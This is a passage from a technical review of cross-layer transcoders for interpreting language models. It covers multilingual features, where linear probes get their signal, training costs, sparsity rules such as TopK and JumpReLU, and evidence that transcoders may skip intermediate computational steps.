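In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2026, first released in November 2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues tested whether this pattern comes from the dominance of English in training data. They trained four 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% to 20%, and the other four languages divided the rest equally. They trained a fifth model without English. They also trained four 4-layer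 models on translated children's stories.

They trained CLTs on these models and gave each feature a multilingual score. If p_l is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l, the score is

−Σ_l p_l ln p_l / ln 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. The researchers averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

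For every training mixture, the average in the 12-layer models was low in early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output. This pattern doesn't require English, because the model trained without it showed the same rise and fall, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues describe the pattern as a property of the architecture. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one family of small models, though they also found the pattern in Llama 3.2 1B. The 4-layer model didn't show the pattern, and all its layers had similar scores.

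A few features in the last layers were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. In the graphs, these features trace back to language-specific features in early layers and to the tokens themselves. When the researchers set the late features for one language to zero and added those of another, words in the new language rose considerably in the model's ranking. Getting exactly the right word usually required changing more features or trying several strengths.

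The scores depend on which features the CLT happened to learn, and a retrained CLT might divide the languages differently. Some independent evidence supports a common stage in the middle layers. Wendler and colleagues had used the logit lens on non-English text and found that middle layers predict English words before words in the target language. This suggests that the common stage leans toward English, which fits Haiku better than it fits a model that never saw English.

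A model can perform better in some languages than in others even when they share its middle layers. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German and updated its CLT to match, the features changed most in the last layers. The Arabic graphs also showed that much of the computation in layers up to the third goes into reassembling words, because the tokenizer often splits Arabic words into small fragments.

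### Where linear probes get their signal

The studies above trace the computation behind a word that the model outputs, but models can also represent information that they never output. Researchers often detect such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. One such probe scores a state h as θ · h, where θ is the direction from the average activation on negative examples to the average on positive ones. The score indicates whether a concept is present, but not how the model computed it.

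In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs that end at a probe's score instead of an output token. The method otherwise stays the same because the score is also a linear function of the residual stream. They used open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and probes for toxicity, sentiment, multi-step reasoning and truthfulness.

Among the layers where each probe was close to its best accuracy, they looked for the one where the average score on positive examples rose most in a single step. In Gemma, this was layer 14 for truthfulness, 15 for reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity. They then compared the probe's graph at that layer with the ordinary graph for the next token, removed the features found in only one graph or in both, and measured the effects in Gemma.

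| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next-token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that models use separable circuits to represent a concept and to choose a word. The toxicity results fit this well. For truthfulness, the features common to both graphs matter most, so the separation is much weaker. The design also makes the conclusion more likely, because the researchers selected each group for its effect on one target and its absence from the other's graph. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features would show how much of the 100% comes from disturbing several hundred features at once.

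In the toxicity graphs, most of the probe's signal comes from two features in the first layer, one for insults about mental ability and one for expletives and slurs. When either is active, the predicted score shifts by more than 17 points. The score rises most steeply at layer 22, but this late rise can mislead because much of what the probe detects comes from words already represented in the first layer. The probe may therefore be measuring offensive vocabulary more than harmful intent.

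The results for the other concepts were less clear. The feature most common in the sentiment graphs was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect reviews rather than their sentiment. The most informative truthfulness features responded to things like place names, which matter because many of the false statements named the wrong city. In Llama, the truthfulness probe was right only 55% of the time, and removing its features had almost no effect on the score. The explanations of the probes' scores depend on the CLT, although the probes do not.

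### Vision and protein models

CLTs also work to some extent on transformers that don't process ordinary language. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) applies them to ESM2, a model of protein sequences. The CLTs recovered 82% to 89% of the model's performance at classifying protein families and predicting function. Circuits with less than 1% of the features kept up to 79% of the model's accuracy.

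In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of the image model CLIP. Averaged over layers, the CLTs left 5% to 15% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. They could replace the MLPs in later layers without lowering classification accuracy.

The cross-layer connections mattered mainly for the extra token that summarizes the whole image, where features from many earlier layers contributed to the MLP outputs. For tokens that represent patches of the image, each layer's MLP output came mostly from features in the same layer, so the CLT behaved much like a set of per-layer transcoders.

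## Training cross-layer transcoders on open models (2025–2026)

Anthropic did not release the software it used to train its CLTs, so other groups wrote their own and trained CLTs on open models. The main obstacle was the size of a CLT, which can have more than ten times as many weights as the model it approximates.

### Where the cost comes from

A feature at layer ℓ of an L-layer model has L − ℓ + 1 decoder vectors. With N features per layer and vectors of width d, the number of decoder weights is

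N · d · (L + (L − 1) + … + 1) = N · d · L(L + 1)/2

The encoders have only N · d · L weights. The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared on Qwen3-8B have L = 36, N = 32,768 and d = 4,096, so they have about 89 billion decoder weights and 4.8 billion encoder weights. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same number of features would have 4.8 billion of each.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of training CLTs on two of Google's open models:

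| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Hours on one H100 GPU, at 50% efficiency | 210 | 3,844 |

The larger run takes 18 times as much compute. The extra features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the model's greater width and depth account for the rest.

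CLTs still matched or beat PLTs trained with the same amount of compute. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features in total to perform equally well. Their software multiplied every decoder vector by its feature's activation, even when that activation was zero. They estimate that skipping inactive features could reduce a CLT's arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers, a much larger reduction than for PLTs.

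Memory often limits training more than arithmetic does. The usual training algorithm, Adam, stores two running averages for every weight. In the joint replication by five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that 16-bit weights worked well but that the averages generally had to stay at 32 bits. Together, the weights and averages take up 10 bytes per weight, or about 940 gigabytes for the Qwen3-8B CLT. Twelve 80-gigabyte GPUs could hold this with almost no room left for activations.

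The training data also takes up a lot of storage. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the MLP inputs and outputs for a billion tokens take up over 130 terabytes. Most groups therefore generate activations during training and shuffle them in a buffer of a million or more tokens. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping shuffling entirely made training less stable but hardly changed the final result. Ameisen and colleagues had found that skipping it made results significantly worse. Large batches may explain the difference, since they already mix many tokens.

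Some researchers reduce the resources needed by covering only part of a model. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a CLT on just two middle layers of a chess model, partly because of limited computing power. This requires only three decoder matrices, but a trace cannot follow computation in the other layers' MLPs.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders of equal size

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs with similar numbers of weights on GPT-2 small, whereas Anthropic's main comparisons matched the number of features. The CLTs had 32,768 features per layer and about 2.3 billion weights, and the PLTs had 131,072 features per layer and about 2.4 billion weights. The researchers trained each on 100 million tokens and calculated replacement scores for 260 prompts.

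Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) at the same sparsity, though not dramatically higher. CLTs also scored higher on Llama 3.2 1B. Their advantage therefore doesn't come only from having more weights, and may come partly from shorter paths, as in Anthropic's graphs.

The advantage may also depend on the kind of model. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an image model with either CLTs or PLTs, using the same sparsity rule, and the model classified images about equally well with both. They kept using CLTs mainly because these show which earlier layers contribute to each output.

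The replication also tested how sparse a CLT should be during training. A researcher can get a small graph by training with few active features or by training with more and pruning the graph afterward, and a combination of the two worked best. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues recommend training with an L0 about five to ten times the number of features per token wanted in the final graph. For a graph with 20 features per token, the training L0 would be 100 to 200.

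### Skip connections

Skip connections, the linear paths in skip transcoders, could give PLTs some of the benefits of a CLT with much less compute. The skip matrix at layer 6 transforms the output of a layer-5 feature, so the feature behaves as if it had a second decoder vector at layer 6, although all features share the same matrix.

On GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0, but their replacement scores were better only at very high sparsity. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped overall, but skip PLTs still scored below CLTs.

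A skip matrix can lower the error without raising the replacement score, because it also passes on earlier errors. Suppose an MLP adds two numbers, a 3 that came from earlier features and a 1 that came from an earlier error node. A sparse feature that reads only the first number predicts 3, which leaves a squared error of 1. A skip matrix that adds both numbers predicts 4 and reduces the squared error to 0, but still only three quarters of the output traces back to features. If the skip matrix amplified the second number, that share would fall.

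McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report a more favorable result for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. Skip connections lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of both PLTs and CLTs. They also concentrated influence in fewer nodes in a graph for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". The graph result doesn't contradict the GPT-2 finding, because it covers only one prompt and the researchers measured how many nodes carry the influence, not how much of it comes from errors.

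Ameisen and colleagues suggested that linear maps between layers, shared by all features, might provide most of the benefit of cross-layer decoders while removing most of the decoder weights. Skip PLTs are similar to this proposal, and they did not match CLTs. They don't test it cleanly, though, because they pass on errors, whereas shared maps that take only the features' outputs as input would not.

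### Incremental cross-layer transcoders

An incremental CLT saves weights by giving each layer a single decoder matrix, which features from all earlier layers share:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^ℓ (a^1 + a^2 + … + a^ℓ)

Feature 7 of layer 3 and feature 7 of layer 5 then write to layer 8 in the same direction. The number of weights is 2 · N · d · L, the same as for PLTs, so it grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. The amount of arithmetic can also match that of PLTs, because the software can keep a running sum of the activations.

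On GPT-2, incremental cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) performed about as well as per-layer transcoders with about as many weights. Adding a skip connection made them perform about as well as ordinary CLTs, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues could not yet explain. They also tried giving each feature one decoder vector for all the layers it writes to, with an adjustable scale and offset for each layer, but this did no better than the incremental version.

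The right amount of sharing is still unclear. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that many decoder weights are redundant, and Demou and colleagues used similar redundancy to build a crosscoder's weights from a smaller set of shared factors. None of the designs tested on GPT-2 clearly improved on the full CLT.

### End-to-end tuning

Ordinary training optimizes a transcoder only to match MLP outputs, so the transcoder may use features for details that don't affect the next word. End-to-end tuning also runs the model with all its MLPs replaced at once, without error corrections, and trains the transcoder to reduce the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's.

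Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues applied this to a skip PLT on GPT-2, giving the two goals equal weight. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the FVU rose only slightly, from 0.226 to 0.23. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so they did not pursue the method further.

One possible explanation is that the tuned transcoders compensate for each other's errors. For example, suppose two MLPs should each add 5 to a word's score, but each transcoder adds only 4.5, for a total of 9 instead of 10. Tuning might change the contributions to 4.4 and 5.6. The total is now 10, so the prediction is right, but the squared error has risen from 0.5 to 0.72. In the attribution graph, the two error nodes contribute 0.6 and −0.6. The replacement score uses absolute values, so these errors don't cancel, and their share of the total rises from 10% to 10.7%.

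The two measures also use different internal states. The divergence is measured in a run where each transcoder reads the imperfect outputs of the earlier ones, so tuning can teach it to correct for their errors. The graph is built with the original model's state restored at every layer, so these corrections serve no purpose there.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results were similarly mixed. Their pruned neurons predicted the next token better than transcoders did. But at typical sparsity levels, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than graphs built from TopK transcoders.

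A low divergence is therefore good evidence that a substitute behaves like the model, but not that its features explain more of each step. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) found that optimizing the replacement score directly gave unstable and noisy results.

### Open software and weights

CLT-Forge is an open library for training CLTs, generating descriptions of their features and building attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer*. Draye and colleagues used it to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training on 307 million tokens took about 17.5 hours on eight H100 GPUs. By the formula above, this CLT has about 18 billion decoder weights.

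Its FVU was about 25% at an L0 of 22.5. The paper doesn't state whether this L0 is per layer or summed across layers, but the low FVU makes a per-layer average more likely. This CLT and a smaller one on GPT-2 both had replacement scores of around 0.8 and completeness scores of around 0.95.

The library can store activations as 8-bit numbers and compress them, which reduces disk use by a factor of up to 3.6 but adds a reconstruction error of 12.5%. It also monitors L0, the number of active features, during training and starts skipping inactive features once this becomes faster. For a CLT with 32 times as many features per layer as the model has dimensions, skipping them is faster below about 100 active features.

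Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, 2025, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). It includes CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, researchers can use PLTs or four-layer crosscoders. The team had deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs before the release, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

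McDougall and colleagues reduced training time by building each CLT from transcoders they had already trained on single layers. Combining all the features would have included many duplicates, so they worked upward from the first layer and, for each feature they chose, excluded the later features whose encoders best matched its decoder. They then trained the combined model while gradually lowering its target L0. This method treats a later feature that responds strongly to an earlier one as a duplicate, but the later feature might instead be the next step in a real circuit.

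Open CLTs also exist for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and, since November 2026, Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B CLT comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who study how a CLT should distribute its active features.

### Choosing features across all layers at once

The usual TopK rule keeps the k strongest features in each layer, regardless of how hard that layer is to predict. Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all L layers together and keeps the K = L · k strongest for each token. Zhuo and colleagues set k to 10 for Qwen3-8B, so 360 of the CLT's nearly 1.2 million features are active for each token.

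A feature's rank depends on its activation multiplied by the norm of its joined decoder vectors:

s_i^ℓ = max(z_i^ℓ, 0) · ‖D_i^ℓ‖

where z_i^ℓ is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with x^ℓ. Suppose two features in layer 1 score 0.9 and 0.4, and two in layer 2 score 2.0 and 1.5. Keeping one per layer selects 0.9 and 2.0, while keeping the best two overall selects 2.0 and 1.5.

The score gives higher values to features that write to many layers. If a layer-1 feature has 36 decoder vectors, each with norm 0.5, the concatenated vectors have a norm of √36 × 0.5 = 3. A last-layer feature with a single decoder vector of norm 0.5 scores one-sixth as high at equal activation.

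Of the four Qwen3-8B CLTs compared earlier, Cross-Layer TopK had the lowest FVU and the highest graph scores. Its FVU was 27.07%, against 27.64% for Per-Layer TopK and 32.17% for JumpReLU, which used 452 active features. The improvement over Per-Layer TopK is modest, and Zhuo and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between training runs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had already tried a rule similar to Cross-Layer TopK in 2025, and their early results were about as good as with ordinary TopK.

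Zhuo and colleagues also tested BatchTopK, which shares the total number of active features across all tokens in a batch as well as all layers. Its FVU was 26.98% during training but 29.04% in use, when each feature needs a fixed threshold because there is no batch to compare against. They estimated each threshold from the batches in which the feature was active. Rare features were active only in batches where they were unusually strong, so their thresholds came out too high, and the number of active features fell from 360 to 289. Cross-Layer TopK avoids this problem because it selects features using only the current token.

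### Speed and scaling

Fixing the number of active features also makes training faster. On 128 GPUs, training ran 2.9 times as fast, with each step taking 0.355 seconds instead of 1.025. At these rates, processing the 3.2 billion training tokens would take about 39 hours instead of 111.

Much of the gain came from dividing the decoder differently among the GPUs. In the slower version, each GPU stores some of the features, computes their part of every prediction, and exchanges these partial predictions, which are long vectors, with the other GPUs. In the faster version, each GPU stores part of every decoder vector, so the GPUs exchange only the few active features. This change made training steps 1.9 times as fast, and the rest of the gain came from skipping inactive features. By the paper's formulas, skipping them cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 55, so memory access and communication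 must account for most of the remaining time. Per-Layer TopK also fixes the number of active features and should benefit just as much.

Zhuo and colleagues then varied the number of features per layer, m, from 8,192 to 32,768, and the number of active features per layer, k, from 5 to 20. The FVU followed

FVU ∝ m^(−0.16) and FVU ∝ k^(−0.13)

Doubling the number of features lowers the FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number of active ones lowers it by about 9%. If the trend for total features continued, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features, and the CLT would have around 7 trillion weights. Both trends cover only a fourfold range, so this extrapolation is very uncertain, but it suggests that larger CLTs alone won't soon eliminate the errors.

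### Conflicting results for JumpReLU

JumpReLU gave the best CLTs in the joint replication on GPT-2 but had the highest error on Qwen3-8B. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Joint replication | Cross-Layer TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | Qwen3-8B, 36 layers |
| Features per layer | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | 100 million | 3.2 billion |
| JumpReLU penalty | tanh, as in the original CLT | squared distance from a target L0 |
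| Comparison | replacement scores over a range of L0 values | FVU and graph scores at one L0 per method |

The penalty is probably an important difference. Zhuo and colleagues used

λ (2/T) (L0 − T)²

with a target T of 360. The cost of one more active feature is the derivative, 4λ(L0 − T)/T. This equals 4λ at an L0 of 720 but only about λ at 452, and it disappears at the target. Training stops reducing L0 when this cost no longer exceeds the benefit of an extra feature, which happened at 452. A larger λ would bring L0 closer to the target, but Zhuo and colleagues found that many features die if L0 falls too fast.

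By the end of their run, 41.2% of the JumpReLU features were dead, compared with about 3% of the TopK features. Dead features don't seem to explain the whole gap in FVU. If the scaling trend for Cross-Layer TopK also held for JumpReLU, losing 41% of the features would raise FVU only from 27.07% to about 29.5%.

The penalty comes from Gemma Scope 2, but Zhuo and colleagues used it differently. They trained from random weights with a fixed target, whereas McDougall and colleagues started their CLTs from trained features and lowered the target gradually. Zhuo and colleagues also started the thresholds at about 0.03, compared with about 1.1 in Anthropic's recipe. Their result shows that one version of JumpReLU performed badly on a large model, but it doesn't show that the original version would. Testing the original version would require training a CLT with the tanh penalty on Qwen3-8B.

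The two groups agree that JumpReLU needs more tuning than TopK. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best penalty depends on both the learning rate and the constant inside the tanh, and that poor choices can leave many features dead. On Llama 3.2 1B, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK performed about equally well. TopK may be the better choice for a large CLT even if a perfectly tuned JumpReLU would match it, because each extra run takes a lot of compute.

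### Which layers are hardest to predict

Cross-Layer TopK moved active features toward the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, which had the highest FVU when every layer had ten active features. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 on average, with a peak of 14.36 at layer 16. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of active features a layer received correlated at 0.85 with its FVU under the fixed allocation.

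This lowered the FVU in the first 27 of the 36 layers, but the FVU rose in the last nine. In layers 15 to 19, the hardest ones, it fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The final layer kept only 0.90 active features on average.

The number of features a layer receives reflects both how hard that layer is to predict and how many layers its features can help predict. An early feature can help predict many later MLP outputs but counts only once toward the total. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it is easy to predict, and several late layers received few although their FVU was around 25% under the fixed allocation.

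Other CLTs distribute their features differently. In Google DeepMind's experiments, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe, the number of active features generally rose with depth and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Lange and colleagues found the opposite in a JumpReLU CLT for GPT-2 small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. When they trained PLTs for all layers jointly, with otherwise matching settings, the number of active features was similar across layers. The imbalance on GPT-2 must therefore come from the cross-layer decoders rather than the model's activations, and Lange and colleagues interpret it as a sign that CLTs skip intermediate steps.

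## Whether cross-layer transcoders skip real intermediate steps (2026)

A CLT feature that reads at layer 2 can write directly to layer 20. If the model reached the same result through an intermediate step at layer 10, the CLT can leave that step out and still predict every MLP output correctly. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues argue that the training objective rewards such omissions. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny network whose weights they set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked.

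### A two-step circuit with known neurons

The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false). It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. It has no attention, only two MLPs that add their outputs to a residual stream. The first MLP has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

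The second has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each of these nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1 and f and g are 0, so i = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, which means true. If d changes to −1, h falls to 0 and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The second MLP uses only the results of the first, so erasing e, f, g and h before it runs would make i = 0 on every input.

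Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 JumpReLU features per layer in the CLT. Both reproduced the two MLPs' outputs perfectly. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT had about two active features per input, and its layer-2 features were never active.

The PLTs kept both steps. Their layer-2 features were active only when the whole expression was true, and read only e, f, g and h. PLTs need some layer-2 feature here because nothing else can write to the second MLP's output. But the residual stream still contains the inputs a, b, c and d there, so the feature could have read them directly.

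The CLT instead learned a lookup table of eight features. Four each detect one of the input combinations that make the expression true, and write the correct outputs for both layers. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs. In an attribution graph, the inputs would lead directly to i, with no connection from e, f, g or h. Because the CLT makes no prediction errors, the graph's replacement and completeness scores would both be perfect despite the missing step.

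### A shortcut that gives the right answers

A simple formula shows that a one-step solution exists. The unit ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) equals 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false. On every other input, the sum before subtracting 3 is at most 2, so the unit is 0. Three similar units, with the signs reversed in one or both pairs, cover the other cases where i is true. The sum of the four units equals i on all 16 inputs. This is an illustration, not the CLT that Lange and colleagues trained, which also had to reproduce the first MLP.

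The four units match the network for all input values between −1 and 1, including fractions, but they can differ outside that range. For a = b = 1, c = 4 and d = −1, the network gives g = 4 and i = 3. In the shortcut, a − b is 0 and c − d is 5, so two of the units each give 2, for a total of 4 instead of 3.

Some readers replied that a one-step account may be good enough if it predicts what the model does on new inputs. Lange agreed that such a test would be useful but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no test of their answers would distinguish them.

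A shortcut that generalizes is good enough for predicting a model's outputs, but not for finding out whether the model worked out an answer in steps or recalled it. The shortcut can misrepresent which of these happened.

In this toy network, a broad enough test of the answers would reveal any such shortcut. A ReLU unit that reads the inputs directly changes slope along a flat boundary that extends indefinitely. The boundary where i becomes positive has corners, so no finite number of these units can match the network on all real inputs. These units can still match it on all the data a CLT is trained on, as the example shows.

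### Why the sparsity penalty favors shortcuts

The original CLT penalty for a feature is λ tanh(c · ‖D‖ · activation), where ‖D‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. A feature with four decoder vectors of norm 1 has a concatenated norm of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four separate features with one such vector each have norms that add up to 4.

The tanh widens the gap. With c = 1 and activations of 1, the penalty is λ tanh(2) ≈ 0.96λ for the single feature and 4λ tanh(1) ≈ 3.05λ for the four features. Once a feature is active, writing to another layer adds very little to the penalty, while activating another feature adds much more. TopK has no such penalty, yet it creates a similar incentive because it limits the number of active features but not the number of layers they write to.

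This reduced penalty also lets a CLT merge an amplification chain into one feature. The training objective reduces the penalty equally whether the model really maintains a feature across ten layers or the CLT's feature bypasses nine of them.

A simplified count shows how the incentive works in the toy network. A transcoder that copies the neurons has three active features on each of the four true inputs, one on each of the eight inputs where only one XOR is true, and none on the other four, for a total of 20 activations over the 16 inputs. A CLT could instead have one feature for each of the 12 inputs with nonzero outputs, for a total of 12 activations. PLTs could use the same table for the first MLP but would still need a layer-2 feature on the four true inputs, for a total of 16.

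The shortcut uses fewer active features but more features overall. With two XOR pairs, four units replace one second-layer neuron. With ten pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 true cases, while the two-step network needs only 21 neurons. A CLT can't store a separate feature for every combination that a language model handles, so it may keep an intermediate step when there are many combinations and skip it when a few are very common. This would fit the Haiku results, in which a CLT found a Texas step between Dallas and Austin.

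This incentive also affects PLTs. In Olah's absolute-value example, a single-layer transcoder memorized one repeated input. But a PLT can only misrepresent what happens inside one MLP, while a CLT can also misrepresent how several MLPs depend on one another.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs skip steps in real models, their feature activity should be disproportionately concentrated in early layers. Lange and colleagues found such a concentration in the first layer of their GPT-2 CLT, but not in matching PLTs. This doesn't show that the CLT skips steps, though, because correctly merging amplification chains would also move activity to earlier layers.

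The pattern isn't universal either, since the Qwen3-8B CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained had the most active features in its middle layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that, in image models, the strongest contributions to a layer's predicted output came from nearby layers.

Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, made with an open CLT and with PLTs from Google's Gemma Scope. They used 60 prompts (the caption of their plot gives 45), divided equally among memorized texts, prompts they wrote themselves and sentences from the internet. For each depth n, they calculated

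share(n) = positive edge weight from features in layers up to n / positive edge weight from all features

where the edges are those in the circuit for the most likely next token. With the PLTs, the share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the CLT, almost all the weight came from the first two layers.

Part of this difference follows from how the graphs assign credit. They assign a CLT edge to the layer where the feature reads, even if most of its effect comes from a decoder vector at a later layer, such as layer 20, whereas a PLT feature reads and writes at the same layer. Different groups also trained the two sets of transcoders, using different methods. A better comparison would use CLTs and PLTs trained in the same way, as in the GPT-2 experiment, and record where each CLT feature writes.

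### Two explanations of a software license

The MIT license, a standard text that accompanies much open-source software, includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. Lange and colleagues used this example to ask whether the model relies only on memory or also on general knowledge of language.

In the PLT graph, two groups of features at the word "or" combine to produce "sell". One group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling", and the other promotes present-tense verbs. The verb features receive input from the verbs earlier in the list, and the "sell" features respond to the "and/or" construction and the context of software licenses. Words specific to the MIT license also have direct connections, which may represent memorization. On this account, the model uses general grammar even in memorized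 text and adds a few memorized associations.

The CLT graph also contains a feature that promotes "sell" and another that is active at exactly the commas in this list. But these features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that represent individual tokens or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the PLTs' verb features. The CLT graph therefore suggests that the model has simply memorized the license.

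To check that the verb features were general, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the first 20 and none of the others. Steering the features in the opposite direction, at 0.7 times their strength, changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same steering had a similar effect on an invented license.

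One reader suggested that the CLT had merely missed a feature in this case. Lange replied that this was the point, since the sparsity penalty encourages CLTs to miss middle-layer features. One example isn't enough to tell whether the penalty was responsible, because a CLT can also lack a feature if it has too few features overall or if training went badly. Lange also mentions an unexplained finding that CLTs do poorly on memorized sequences. If that happened here, some of the missing computation might belong to error nodes rather than early features.

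The PLTs could also be wrong. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table and that the PLTs may have invented the intermediate structure. The steering result doesn't rule this out. The steered features are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the model's last, so changing them may just make present-tense verbs less likely in the output. This would happen even if the model doesn't normally use the features to predict "sell".

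A more informative test would change the earlier verbs in the input to "publishing, distributing, sublicensing". If the PLT account is right, the model should then tend toward "selling". A model that had only memorized the license should be less affected by the grammar, although the unfamiliar wording might disrupt its recall.

### Other tests of open CLTs

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, a species that biologists study in place of another. Several studies have checked how faithful CLTs are as stand-ins for the original model.

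Shabalin and Piotrowski examined open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated how much of its writing goes to later layers:

cross-layer ratio = squared decoder norms at later layers / squared decoder norms at all layers

A feature with equal decoder norms at its own layer and four later ones has a ratio of 4/5 = 0.8. The ratio correlated negatively with how closely the feature's encoder matched any neuron in the layer it reads from, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. Features that didn't match a neuron generally had ratios above 0.8, while a distinct group of neuron-like features in late layers had ratios around 0.5.

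Shabalin and Piotrowski interpret this correlation as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that several layers really compute together might not resemble any single neuron either. The correlation would be stronger evidence if the high-ratio features also failed to predict how the later MLPs respond to changes in their inputs.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, changed the model and kept the CLT fixed. They used MEMIT, which alters the weights of several MLPs to replace one fact with another, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. In 20 trials on Gemma 2 2B, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related facts that the edit was not meant to affect.

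The replacement score can detect a change in mechanism that alters the MLP outputs, because the CLT's predictions become wrong and the error nodes grow. The toy network shows that the score can't detect a change in the intermediate steps that leaves those outputs the same.

Friedman and Song also identified the features that became active after an edit and activated them in the unedited model. Across 24 edits, activating the top 5% of these features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by their influence in the whole graph. The two sets suppressed the old answer about equally well. These figures use the intervention strength and layer range that worked best for each set, so they show that CLT features can affect the model in the expected direction but not that the graph predicts the size of the effect.

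Researchers at Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the connections between CLT features contain some information about the features' effects. They studied two features that both appeared to represent "green". Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the color of grass from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The second feature connected mainly to features for color codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

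The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group affecting the answer to a given prompt. They asked a language model to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
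|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its strongest later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, but the rankings were still closer to chance than to perfect. The test also measures only whether a feature matters, not whether the steps between it and the answer are right.

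### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to change the sparsity penalty. The new penalty would add the norms of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking their joint norm, so four unit vectors would count as 4 whether they belong to one feature or four. They had not tested this. Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, tried it and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The decoder norms became more varied, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

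The tanh may explain why the change had so little effect. In the earlier example, with c = 1 and activations of 1, the penalties in units of λ are as follows.

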